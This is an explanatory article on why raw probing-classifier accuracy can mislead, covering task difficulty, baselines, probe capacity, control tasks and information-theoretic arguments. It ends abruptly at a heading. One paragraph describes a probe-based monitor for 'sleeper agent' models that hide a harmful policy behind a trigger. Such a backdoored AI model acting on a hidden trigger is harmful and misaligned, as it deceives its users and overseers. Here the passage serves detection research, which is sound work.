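# Why raw probing accuracy can mislead: task difficulty, probe capacity and confounds in measuring what representations contain

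## What does a probe measure, and what is its accuracy taken to show?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called its activations. Training, not a human designer, determines what these numbers represent. Probing is one of the main methods for finding out what information they carry. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict that property from one layer's activations alone. The activations the probe receives are the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. The labelled prediction task used to train and test the probe is the *auxiliary task*, as opposed to the network's own task, such as predicting the next word of a text.

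*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey, traces probing to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Over the next three years, other groups applied the same idea to translation systems, sentence embeddings and image classifiers. They shared the complaint that these models were hard to interpret. A benchmark score measures a whole system's performance at once, whereas a probe isolates one simple property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing representations.

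### A probing experiment, step by step

Part-of-speech tagging, the task of giving each word in a sentence its grammatical class, is a good running example because researchers have probed for it since the early days of probing. A dictionary is enough to tag most words correctly, but others depend on context. For example, "drink" is a verb in "to drink" and a noun in "the drink".

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. The experimenter first freezes the network so its weights don't change while the probe trains. Otherwise, training the probe would also change the network, and the score would apply to a different network from the one under study.

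The experimenter then feeds sentences to the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, in this case layer 30, where each position in the text has a vector of 4,096 numbers. Language models split text into pieces that are often shorter than words, so the experimenter must choose which piece's vector represents a word. Bondielli and colleagues matched pieces to words by their character positions and used the vector of each word's leftmost piece, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available there. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used the last piece, citing evidence that it carries word-level meaning. Both choices are defensible, but the probe receives different vectors depending on which one is used.

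The vectors then need labels. Bondielli and colleagues took the labels from the GUM treebank, a collection of 14,353 English sentences (252,284 tokens) from genres that include academic writing, news and social media. Every word in the treebank already has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. Each training example for the probe pairs a vector of activations with a tag.

The experimenter trains the probe on some of these pairs, adjusting its weights to reduce prediction errors, and tests it on the rest. The *raw accuracy* is the share of tags the probe predicts correctly on the held-out pairs. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, it was 0.92.

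*Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), a blog post by John Hewitt, uses the standard distinction between a word type, the word in the abstract, and a word token, one occurrence of it in a text. A held-out test set of new sentences contains new tokens, but most of their types also occur in the training sentences. A probe that has only stored the usual tag of each frequent word will therefore do well on the test.

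### Linear and multilayer probes

The simplest common probe is linear. Write h for the activation vector, with d entries, and k for the number of possible labels. The probe computes

softmax(Ah + b),

where A is a matrix with k rows and d columns, and b is a vector of k constants. Each row of A gives one label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function exponentiates the k scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities. The prediction is the label with the highest one.

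A multilayer probe puts a hidden layer in between:

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)),

with constants omitted. The matrix W₁ maps the activations to a set of hidden units, g sets negative values to zero, and W₂ maps the result to label scores. Because of g, a multilayer probe can respond to combinations of features in ways that no single weighted sum can. It is also much larger. For 17 tags and 4,096 activations, a linear probe has about 70,000 adjustable numbers; with 1,000 hidden units, a multilayer probe has about 4.1 million.

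A larger probe does not necessarily score higher. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank. The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and the other 97.3%. Accuracy alone does not show whether these two very different probes predicted the tags in the same way.

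Belinkov writes probing performance as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g now stands for the probe, f for the network, D_O for the data used to train the network and D_P for the data used to train and test the probe. Papers tend to report the result as a fact about f, though it depends on all four. It also depends on details of the probe's training. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation, the choice of optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unequal class sizes and the split between training and test data. Belinkov gives the example of a hypothetical experiment that yields 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

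### The usual inference

Researchers nonetheless draw conclusions from such scores, and the reasoning usually runs like this:

1. A probe predicts property Y from the network's activations, on held-out inputs, with high accuracy.
2. A probe can do this only if the activations encode Y.
3. The activations encode Y only if the network has learned Y.
4. Therefore, the network has learned Y.

Few papers explicitly state the inference from high probing accuracy to the claim that a representation encodes a property. Hewitt's post describes a somewhat weaker version as the accepted claim, in which high accuracy *relative to a baseline* implies that the representation encoded the property and that the probe found it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) identifies the same implicit step from "linearly decodable" to "learned" in work on image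 models.

The argument relies on two senses of "encode". In the weak sense, activations encode Y if someone could compute Y from them. Premise 2 is then nearly trivial, but premise 3 is false. Hewitt gives the example of a camera in his post. A good classifier can label the objects in a photograph, but no one concludes that the camera learned to classify images, because the pixels only preserved the information the classifier needed. In the strong sense, activations encode Y if the network itself draws the distinction, for example by representing nouns and verbs differently because they are nouns and verbs. This makes premise 3 much more plausible, but premise 2 fails because the probe may compute Y from other information in the vector.

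### Other sources of accuracy

Label frequency can also raise a probe's score, as the running example shows. If one token in a hundred is an interjection, a probe that never outputs "interjection" is 99% accurate at the yes-or-no task of spotting them, without using the activations. Bondielli and colleagues weighted the classes to offset differences in label frequency, and also reported macro F1, which gives each of the 17 tags equal weight. The layer-30 probe had an accuracy of 0.92 but a macro F1 of 0.84, because the common tags raise the accuracy.

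Probe accuracy also reflects information that the architecture passes on from the input. Bondielli and colleagues trained another probe on the model's input embeddings, where the vector for a piece of text depends on that piece alone and not on its context. This probe reached 0.88, so most of what a probe can achieve at layer 30 was already available before the first layer, and the context-dependent computation in between accounts for about four points. Training did shape those embeddings, however. To see what a network contributes without training, Hewitt and Liang left the context-processing layers of an ELMo-like network at random weights, and a linear probe still scored 96.3%.

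The probe's own learning is a third source of accuracy. Hewitt's post describes a toy language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a representation that assigns each word one of only two symbols, M or N. A probe given only the symbols cannot separate R from S, and its errors correctly show that the representation does not distinguish them. If the representation also encodes each word's identity, as real ones generally do, the probe can memorise from its training labels which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises and hides the missing distinction, although the representation's own categories are no finer than before. Control tasks, which give each word type a random label, measure how much a probe can memorise in this way.

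Finally, the labels may correlate with some other property. Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe sensitive to how common a word is would get some tags right for the wrong reason. Bondielli and colleagues found a similar problem in a small set of their own test sentences, many of which began with "I". Certain features of the model seemed to respond to the opening word's part of speech. When the researchers put a different kind of word in front, the features responded to that word instead, so they were tracking position in the sentence rather than grammar. Outside grammar, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for the truth of a statement failed on simple negations, which led other researchers to suspect that the probes had found features that merely correlate with truth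 in the training data.

### Four claims that one accuracy is used to support

Some of the confusion arises because "the network represents parts of speech" can mean at least four things, and authors often cite the same accuracy as evidence for any of them. Belinkov complains that researchers in this literature use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely.

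**The information is present.** This claim concerns what anyone could in principle recover from the activations. Information theory expresses it as the mutual information between tag and activations, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the tag. Held-out accuracy well above what label frequencies alone would give is good evidence for it. But the claim is weak, because the original sentence also contains the information. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Inferring absence from low accuracy is even less reliable. Early papers took low accuracy to mean that the property was missing, but *Excess Separability* (2026) reports the current consensus that a negative result is only weak evidence of absence.

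**The information is easy to read out.** This claim makes sense only for a stated type of probe, most often a linear one, because ease depends on the probe. Information can be present but hard for that type of probe to read out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so the linear probes had missed structure that was present.

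A probe's accuracy on a trained network cannot by itself establish that training put the information there. That claim concerns the difference training made, so the accuracy has to be compared with that of a probe on the same architecture before training. Kutluozen and colleagues show that a sufficiently rich set of random features also permits an accurate linear readout.

**The network uses it.** Probing accuracy supports this claim least. The probe and the network are trained separately, and the procedure doesn't test whether the network's later layers use what the probe found. Barez and colleagues note that a vector may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, and the interventions that Belinkov reviews gave mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for whether a verb's subject is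 singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, which suggests that it uses this information. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations and measured how much its word predictions suffered. High probing accuracy for a property did not reliably go with a large loss when that property was removed. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations.

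The 0.92 score for part of speech in Llama-3-8B is therefore solid evidence that the model's representations contain this information. If the probe is linear, the score is also fair evidence that the information is easy to read out. It doesn't show how much training contributed, and Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that only causal interventions could establish that the model uses the information.

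### The case for probes

Probing is still a reasonable method, partly because it takes little computation. The network has to be run but not trained, and one version of the linear probe has an exact solution that a computer can find in a single calculation. This let Li and Subramani probe every layer of 25 language models in six languages. Barez and colleagues recommend probes as an efficient first step that yields candidates for slower causal tests.

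Some uses of a probe also require only that the information be decodable. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. The detector used a single direction in activation space, found with examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation). Such a monitor needs a reliable signal, and it matters less whether the model itself relies on that signal.

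Probing also turns a vague idea into a hypothesis that an experiment can refute. "The model has a notion of part of speech" is hard to test. Hewitt's post replaces it with the hypothesis that the representation has features that predict the property. A specific family of functions must be able to access these features after a specific training procedure on a specific dataset, and the features must generalise to held-out examples better than those of a baseline representation. This hypothesis covers less than most readers want to know.

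Raw accuracy is probably most useful for comparing representations on one fixed task. Belinkov doubts that probes support absolute judgments of a representation's quality but is more hopeful about relative ones. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), researchers ran the same part-of-speech probes at nine layers of a language model before and after further training. Accuracy rose in the later layers, both in runs that included special part-of-speech material and in matched runs without it, so the researchers subtracted the matched runs' scores to isolate the material's effect. When the labels and type of probe are held fixed, such a subtraction largely removes the effect of task difficulty.

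Differences in task difficulty can affect comparisons of probe accuracy between tasks. Li and Subramani probed for two properties of English words: inflection, such as past tense or plural, and dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Linear probe accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 or above at all layers, while accuracy for dictionary form started high and fell in later layers. Li and Subramani find it plausible that the models retain grammar and lose word identity, but they caution that task difficulty could explain part of the gap because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from.

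## How can an easier task reverse a comparison between two concepts?

Li and Subramani's caution about inflections and dictionary forms applies to any comparison between concepts. A probe scores higher on a concept when the network represents it better, but also when the task is easier. Suppose the network represents concept B better than concept A, but A has the easier task. If the difference in difficulty has the larger effect, A will have the higher raw accuracy.

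### What makes a task easy for a probe

With k equally common labels, a random guess is right 1/k of the time. That is 50% for two labels and about 2% for the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank. Guessing is easier still when some labels are more common than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish a model's refusals from its wrong answers. Of the 549 responses, 402 were wrong answers, so a rule that always predicts "wrong answer" is 73.2% accurate. The probe's 89.4% is therefore less impressive than it looks, though it still reduces the errors from 147 to 58. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes, was 0.874, compared with 0.5 for the constant rule.

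When one label is very rare, accuracy can also hide information that the probe has found. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies when a system should intervene in a conversation, and in its data, always predicting the more common label is already highly accurate. The paper therefore mainly reports AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An uninformative probe has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the label frequencies. AUROC corrects for differences in label frequency but not for other sources of difficulty.

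A task may also be easier because the input text determines the label more directly. Researchers can estimate this by training a classifier on the text alone, usually on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to rare words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a probe sorted questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which grades questions by the kind of thinking they demand. The probe reached 90% accuracy, but a TF-IDF classifier reached 73%, so word choice alone was enough to achieve most of the probe's improvement over the 16.7% expected by chance.

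The size of this effect varies between concepts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a comparison of TF-IDF classifiers with probes that the researchers transferred to the language model Qwen-3B without using labels:

| Concept | Text alone (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | +0.049 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.932 | −0.049 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | +0.132 |

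The three probe scores are within 0.034 of each other, but their differences from the text baseline range from −0.049 to +0.132. Sentiment is harder to detect from word counts because it depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". The text classifiers had labelled examples and the transferred probes did not, so the comparison isn't quite even, and the jailbreaking result does not show that the model lacks the concept.

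The choice of negative examples can affect probe scores even more. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts on three language models, with equal numbers of positive and negative passages and nearly the same sample size for most concepts. The average AUROC was 0.94 for bureaucratic language and 0.41 for legal formality, although the two concepts sound closely related. For bureaucratic language, the positive passages came from summaries of US bills and the negatives from Yelp reviews, so the probe could use any difference between legislation and reviews. For legal formality, the negatives were the same legal passages with the legal markers removed or paraphrased into plain language, so topic and most of the vocabulary could not help the probe.

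Agarwal attributes the low scores to limits in the models' representations at the chosen layers. The method of constructing negatives could also explain them, and the scores can't separate the two explanations because the concepts and the method changed together. Missing information alone would not explain an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. One possible cause is that a passage and its rewritten version were sometimes split between the training and test data. A probe that had learned to recognise the passage from one version would then give the other the wrong label.

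Label noise lowers the best score any probe can reach. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a probe that predicts every true label will score about 90%. Some correct labels also can't be fully predicted from the input. The 113 two-class tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) include detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence and predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. The sentence completely determines the first label, but the headline only partly determines the second, because an editor also considers what else happened that day. A higher score on the "living room" task would therefore be weak evidence that the model represents that concept better.

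Kantamneni and colleagues treated noise, label imbalance and scarce data as separate kinds of difficulty. They flipped up to half of the training labels, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) shows the effect of training size for a linear probe on Qwen-3-8B that learned to recognise sentences about environmental matters. Accuracy rose from 0.907 with 100 labelled sentences to 0.932 with 250, 0.942 with 500 and 0.952 with 1,000. The network was the same throughout, so a concept with ten times as many labels could gain four or five percentage points from the extra labels alone.

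Two concepts with equally large datasets can differ in difficulty because one has very few positive examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared spam detectors trained on balanced sets with detectors trained on sets that had many extra negatives. The extra negatives raised the best probes' average AUROC by 0.045 when there were 1 to 10 positives, but made no difference when there were 50 to 150.

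### An invented example with two concepts

Suppose an experimenter could measure what a probe would score without the network's learned contribution, using only the input, the architecture and the probe's own learning. In this invented example, the baseline for concept A is 80%, and the score rises to 85% with the learned contribution. For concept B, the score rises from 40% to 60%.

Raw accuracy is 25 points higher for A than for B, but training the network added 5 points for A and 20 for B. If the question is what the network has learned, raw accuracy therefore ranks the two concepts in the wrong order.

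Now make A's task easier, so that its score goes from 90% to 95%. The gain is still 5 points, against 20 for B. However, the baseline for A made errors on 10% of the examples, and the network's contribution removed half of them. For B, it removed 20 points of error out of 60, or a third. With p₀ for the baseline and p₁ for the full score, the two measures are

gain = p₁ − p₀

share of errors removed = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

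| Concept | Baseline | Full score | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 25% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 33% |
| A, easier task | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 50% |

Both measures put B ahead in the original version, but they disagree in the easier one, and the accuracies alone don't determine which is right. The gain counts every point equally, although the last few points before 100% are often the hardest to achieve. The share of errors removed gives those points more weight, but it assumes that a perfect score is possible. If noisy labels limited accuracy on B to 70%, the network would have removed 20 of the 30 points of removable error, or 67%, and B would be ahead again.

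Subtracting a baseline does not by itself put two tasks on a common scale, because the difference still depends on how high the baseline was and how much room was left above it. Reporting the probe's score and the baseline for each concept, and not just the difference, at least lets a reader check whether the ranking holds under a different measure. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), which presents a framework for deciding how many examples a probing comparison needs, leaves comparisons between tasks as an open problem.

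The baseline task can also differ in difficulty from the original. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, identified this problem in their earlier experiment on a model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. For their baseline, they changed the meanings of the robot's commands and used a probe to predict the robot's position and direction under the new meanings. Two commands that originally affected neither now turned the robot, so there were more changes to track. Accuracy fell, but the harder task could have caused the drop, rather than anything the model had learned. They now require a baseline task to be no harder than the original.

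Reversals also occur in real experiments. Jin and Rinard found one between two sets of grid-world measurements, and Hewitt and Liang found one between two layers of ELMo.

### A theory of linear bias probes

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, set out how several sources of difficulty combine in one kind of experiment. In a bias audit, a linear probe tries to predict a demographic attribute, such as gender, from a language model's representations of texts. In their theory, the probe's score depends jointly on five quantities:

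- Class separation, s, is the distance between the average representations of the two groups, measured relative to the spread within each group.
- Signal purity, α, is the share of texts that contain a demographic marker, such as the word "woman". The remaining texts are neutral.
- Curvature, κ, describes how strongly the surface on which the representations lie bends. A linear probe works with straight-line distances, and on a sphere these can't exceed 2/√κ, however far apart two groups are along the surface.
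- Intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which the representations vary. With n training examples, the error that a probe cannot avoid in the worst case grows in proportion to √(d/n).
- Sample size, n, affects both how well the probe learns and how precisely the experimenter can measure its score.

Their main formula gives the highest AUROC that a linear probe can reach at a given purity:

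AUROC_max(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. AUROC compares one random text from each group, and the three terms correspond to the three possible cases. With probability α², both texts contain markers, and the separation is s. With probability 2α(1−α), only one does, and the separation is s/2 because the theory places neutral texts halfway between the groups. With probability (1−α)², neither does, and the probe can only guess, which gives the factor of 1/2. The formula assumes that marked and neutral representations follow normal distributions with the same spread. Under these assumptions, it is also an upper bound on the AUROC of non-linear probes.

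Differences in purity can reverse a comparison. Suppose one concept has a separation of 2 and markers in every text, while another has a separation of 8 and markers in half the texts. The formula gives a maximum AUROC of 0.92 for the first and 0.87 for the second, although the second concept's groups are four times as far apart in the texts where the concept appears.

Hai and Li tested the theory on six models (four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. They began with minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the marker, such as "man" or "woman". For these pairs α is 1, and the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. Hai and Li then built sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% had markers. With the same models and the same kind of probe, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The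 formula gives a maximum of about 0.755 at this purity, and they attribute the gap to the limited training data.

Using the separation measured once on the minimal pairs, the formula predicted AUROC at nine levels of purity with a median error of 0.015. This is limited evidence for the geometry, because the measured separations were all above 8, where the curve hardly depends on s. The experimenters also gave the neutral sentences random labels, so adding them had to lower the score. The experiment does confirm the arithmetic of dilution well. The evidence for curvature comes mainly from synthetic data, and Hai and Li use it only as a qualitative explanation for language models.

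The assumption that neutral sentences are uninformative also doesn't hold in natural text. A gender probe trained only on sentences with explicit gender markers could predict whether an unmarked sentence named a stereotypically male or female occupation, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. If the labels in a real corpus follow such stereotypes, counting explicit markers will underestimate the signal, and the formula's predictions can be wrong.

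#### When a low score means too little data

A probe AUROC near 0.5 may mean that the representations contain no linear signal, or that the audit was too small to detect one. Hai and Li treat this as a question of statistical power. If scores and labels are unrelated, the AUROC on n held-out texts, half from each group, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts this is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above chance.

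Their procedure begins before any probing. The auditor measures the purity of the corpus and chooses the smallest separation worth detecting, an acceptable false-alarm rate and a desired chance of detection. The formula then gives E, the expected maximum AUROC minus 0.5, and the number of held-out texts must be at least

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3E²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal values for the chosen false-alarm rate and chance of detection. For a separation of 1, a purity of 0.3, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, E is about 0.081 and n is about 310.

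If the corpus is smaller than this, the auditor should report that the audit is underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. If it is large enough, a score below the detection threshold is evidence against a linear signal of the chosen size. An auditor who pools scores from cross-validation needs nearly twice as many texts, because pooled scores vary more than scores from a single held-out set. The calculation also assumes an ideal probe. In Hai and Li's synthetic tests, trained probes needed about twice the purity that the theory predicted, so the required sample should be treated as a minimum.

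Two corpora of equal size can have very different statistical power, which matters when comparing concepts. An audit could detect gender but miss religion simply because fewer of its texts mention religion.

### Comparing networks on the same task

Comparing raw accuracy between networks is safer than comparing it between concepts, provided that the task, data and probe stay the same. If one network then scores reliably higher, its representations made this task easier for this probe. This conclusion is limited, but it doesn't require putting two tasks on a common scale.

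The task can still be too easy to reveal a difference. On Hai and Li's minimal pairs, every score was 1.000, even though the measured separation ranged from about 8 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B to about 40 for age in the largest GPT-2. They advise against ranking models on such data. On the harder dataset, with a purity of 0.3, combinations of concept and model with larger separations tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.85).

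Rankings can also change with the setup. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, found that the size of the probing dataset and the type of classifier sometimes affected results substantially, and that results for English did not carry over to other languages. In Agarwal's scores, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.777 and Gemma-2-9B 0.764 when a passage was represented by the vector of its last token, but Gemma led by 0.775 to 0.767 when it was represented by the mean of all its token vectors. These gaps are close to the benchmark's margin of error, so they are weak evidence for either ranking.

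Comparing layers within one network has similar problems. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) varied the difficulty of a word-classification task by changing how many examples a word needed for inclusion. A lower minimum made the task harder by admitting more words, many of them rare. On the harder versions, the linear-probe results rose between some layers. As the task became easier, the curve gradually changed until it never rose from one layer to the next. An experimenter looking for the layer that best represents words could therefore get a different answer by changing the vocabulary.

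The same type of probe may have different capacity on two networks. The linear part-of-speech probe that has about 70,000 adjustable numbers on Llama-3-8B would have about 13,000 on the smallest GPT-2, whose representations have 768 entries. The wider network may score higher partly because its probe has more capacity to fit the labels.

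## How powerful should the probe be?

Experimenters can change a probe's capacity, for example by adding hidden layers, but they disagree about how much capacity it should have. Some restrict the probe so that it can't learn the task by itself. Others want the most accurate probe they can train, because a weak probe misses information that the network encodes non-linearly.

Choosing a linear or a non-linear probe does not always change the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used linear probes to look for direction, angle and orientation, because a non-linear probe might solve the task on its own. When the researchers checked their results with non-linear probes, accuracy rose, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored higher than LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy still climbed up to layer 20 and then declined. Belinkov mentions a few earlier studies with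 the same pattern, but warns that the ranking of two representations can reverse once researchers correct the scores for memorisation.

The choice of probe made a large difference in a well-known case recounted in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers probed a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello to see whether its activations encoded the state of the board. Linear probes for the colour of the piece on each square had high error rates, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded too, after researchers changed the labels to record whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

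To see why this helped, let a be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if that player is Black and 0 otherwise. The piece is black exactly when a and b are equal. No weighted sum of a and b can separate the black pieces from the white ones, but a probe with a hidden layer can. If the network encodes ownership and turn as two separate features, the non-linear probe may have computed the colour from them.

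Both sides can use this example. The linear probes failed even though the model represented the board, so a researcher who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that it did not. But the non-linear probe's success did not show what form the representation took. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap between linear and non-linear probes as a sign of non-linear representation. In the Othello model, however, the board was linearly decodable, and the gap arose because the labels did not match the categories the network used.

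### The mutual-information argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the most developed case for powerful probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. By their definition, probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a label.

Let T be the part-of-speech tag of a randomly chosen word token and R its representation. The entropy

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

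is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone looks at the representation. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

With eight equally common tags, H(T) is 3 bits. If the representation always narrows the choice to two equally likely tags, H(T|R) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 bits.

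Computing H(T|R) exactly would require the true probability of each tag given each representation, which nobody knows. A probe supplies an estimate of these probabilities. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct tag, satisfies

cross-entropy = H(T|R) + KL.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy can only underestimate the mutual information, apart from sampling error in the test set. A better probe has a smaller KL term and gives a tighter estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. They also reject the worry that a powerful probe might merely "learn the task". A probe can predict tags from a representation only if the information is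 there, so on their definition learning the task and finding the information are the same.

The next part of the argument relies on the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. For any function f, I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X), which means that processing data can lose information about T but can't add any. Let S be the sentence and R(S) its representation, taken as the whole sequence of vectors. Then:

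1. The network computes R(S) from S, so I(T; R(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
2. Suppose that different sentences always have different representations. Then some function recovers S from R(S).
3. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R(S)).
4. The two inequalities can both hold only if I(T; R(S)) = I(T; S).

So a representation never holds more information about the tags than the sentence does, and it holds exactly as much if the sentence can be recovered from it. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption in step 2 mild because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so even if each sentence were given a random vector, the probability that any two would match is zero. They ignore the finite precision of computers, and that precision limit makes exact recovery less certain in practice.

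This result undermines the definition that led to it. If the assumption holds, every layer of every network, trained or untrained, has the same mutual information with the tags, so the quantity cannot rank layers or models. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that a perfect probe would provide insights about language and not about the representations. They recommend that future work define *ease of extraction*, but do not attempt a definition themselves.

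Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues rejected. They rewrite the probe's loss as

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL.

A low loss can therefore come from a representation with high mutual information or from a probe that has learned the true probabilities well. These causes are distinct, even though a probe can learn only if the information is present. If step 2 holds, H(T) and I(T;R) are the same for every layer, so any difference in loss between layers comes entirely from the KL term. A probing experiment then measures how well this probe, with this much data, learned to use each layer.

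### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues do offer a way to put a probe's score in context. A *control function* c turns the representation into a deliberately poorer one. The control functions in their experiments map a token's vector back to its word type and then look up a fixed vector for that type, which removes the influence of the sentence. The *gain* is the information that this step loses:

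gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

In practice, the experimenter trains one probe on the network's vectors and another on the fixed vectors, then subtracts the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. The difference estimates how much information the context adds beyond the word itself.

They ran this experiment on multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The fixed vectors were fastText embeddings, which a separate system had learned from large amounts of text. The English tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.23, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean. The estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages,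 including Turkish, where the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits and the probe on fastText left 0.23.

The true gain can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to probes that had too little training data to extract all the information in BERT's vectors. Their other control supports this explanation. A one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position assigned to the word and 0 elsewhere, identifies the word type exactly, so it carries at least as much information about the tag as any fastText vector for that type. Yet the one-hot vectors left 0.64 bits of uncertainty in English, compared with 0.39 for fastText. A probe on one-hot vectors learns nothing about words missing from its training data, whereas fastText gives similar vectors to similar words. The estimates were meant to measure the amount of information, but with real datasets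 they also measure how easily a probe can learn to use it.

The gain was more informative for a task that depends more on context, naming the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. On this task, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in all eleven languages, with the largest in English, at 0.55 bits or 12.2% of the entropy.

#### Comparing gain with selectivity

Zhu and Rudzicz compared this criterion with *selectivity*, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. The control for selectivity changes the labels, while the control for the gain changes the representation. When both are measured in cross-entropy, each gives a difference in mutual information with an error that is, up to a constant, the KL term for the real task minus the KL term for the control. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore regard the two criteria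 as equivalent and recommend either over the raw loss.

The equivalence is exact only if the random labels are independent of the representation and the control function's output is independent of the tags. The published controls meet neither condition. Hewitt and Liang give each word type one fixed random label, so a representation that encodes the word also determines its label. The fastText vectors that Pimentel and colleagues use as a control are far from independent of the English tags, since they remove all but 0.39 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about them.

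The empirical evidence that selectivity and gain are equivalent is also weaker than published descriptions suggest. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings on English, French and Spanish and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, yet they report that the two rankings "highly agree", and Belinkov's survey describes the criteria as almost equivalent. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that these correlations are as high as those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ran from 0.06 to 0.18. This suggests that all these rankings are unstable across probe settings. Experimenters who choose a probe by selectivity can't assume that they would have chosen the same one by gain.

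### Information that a given probe can use

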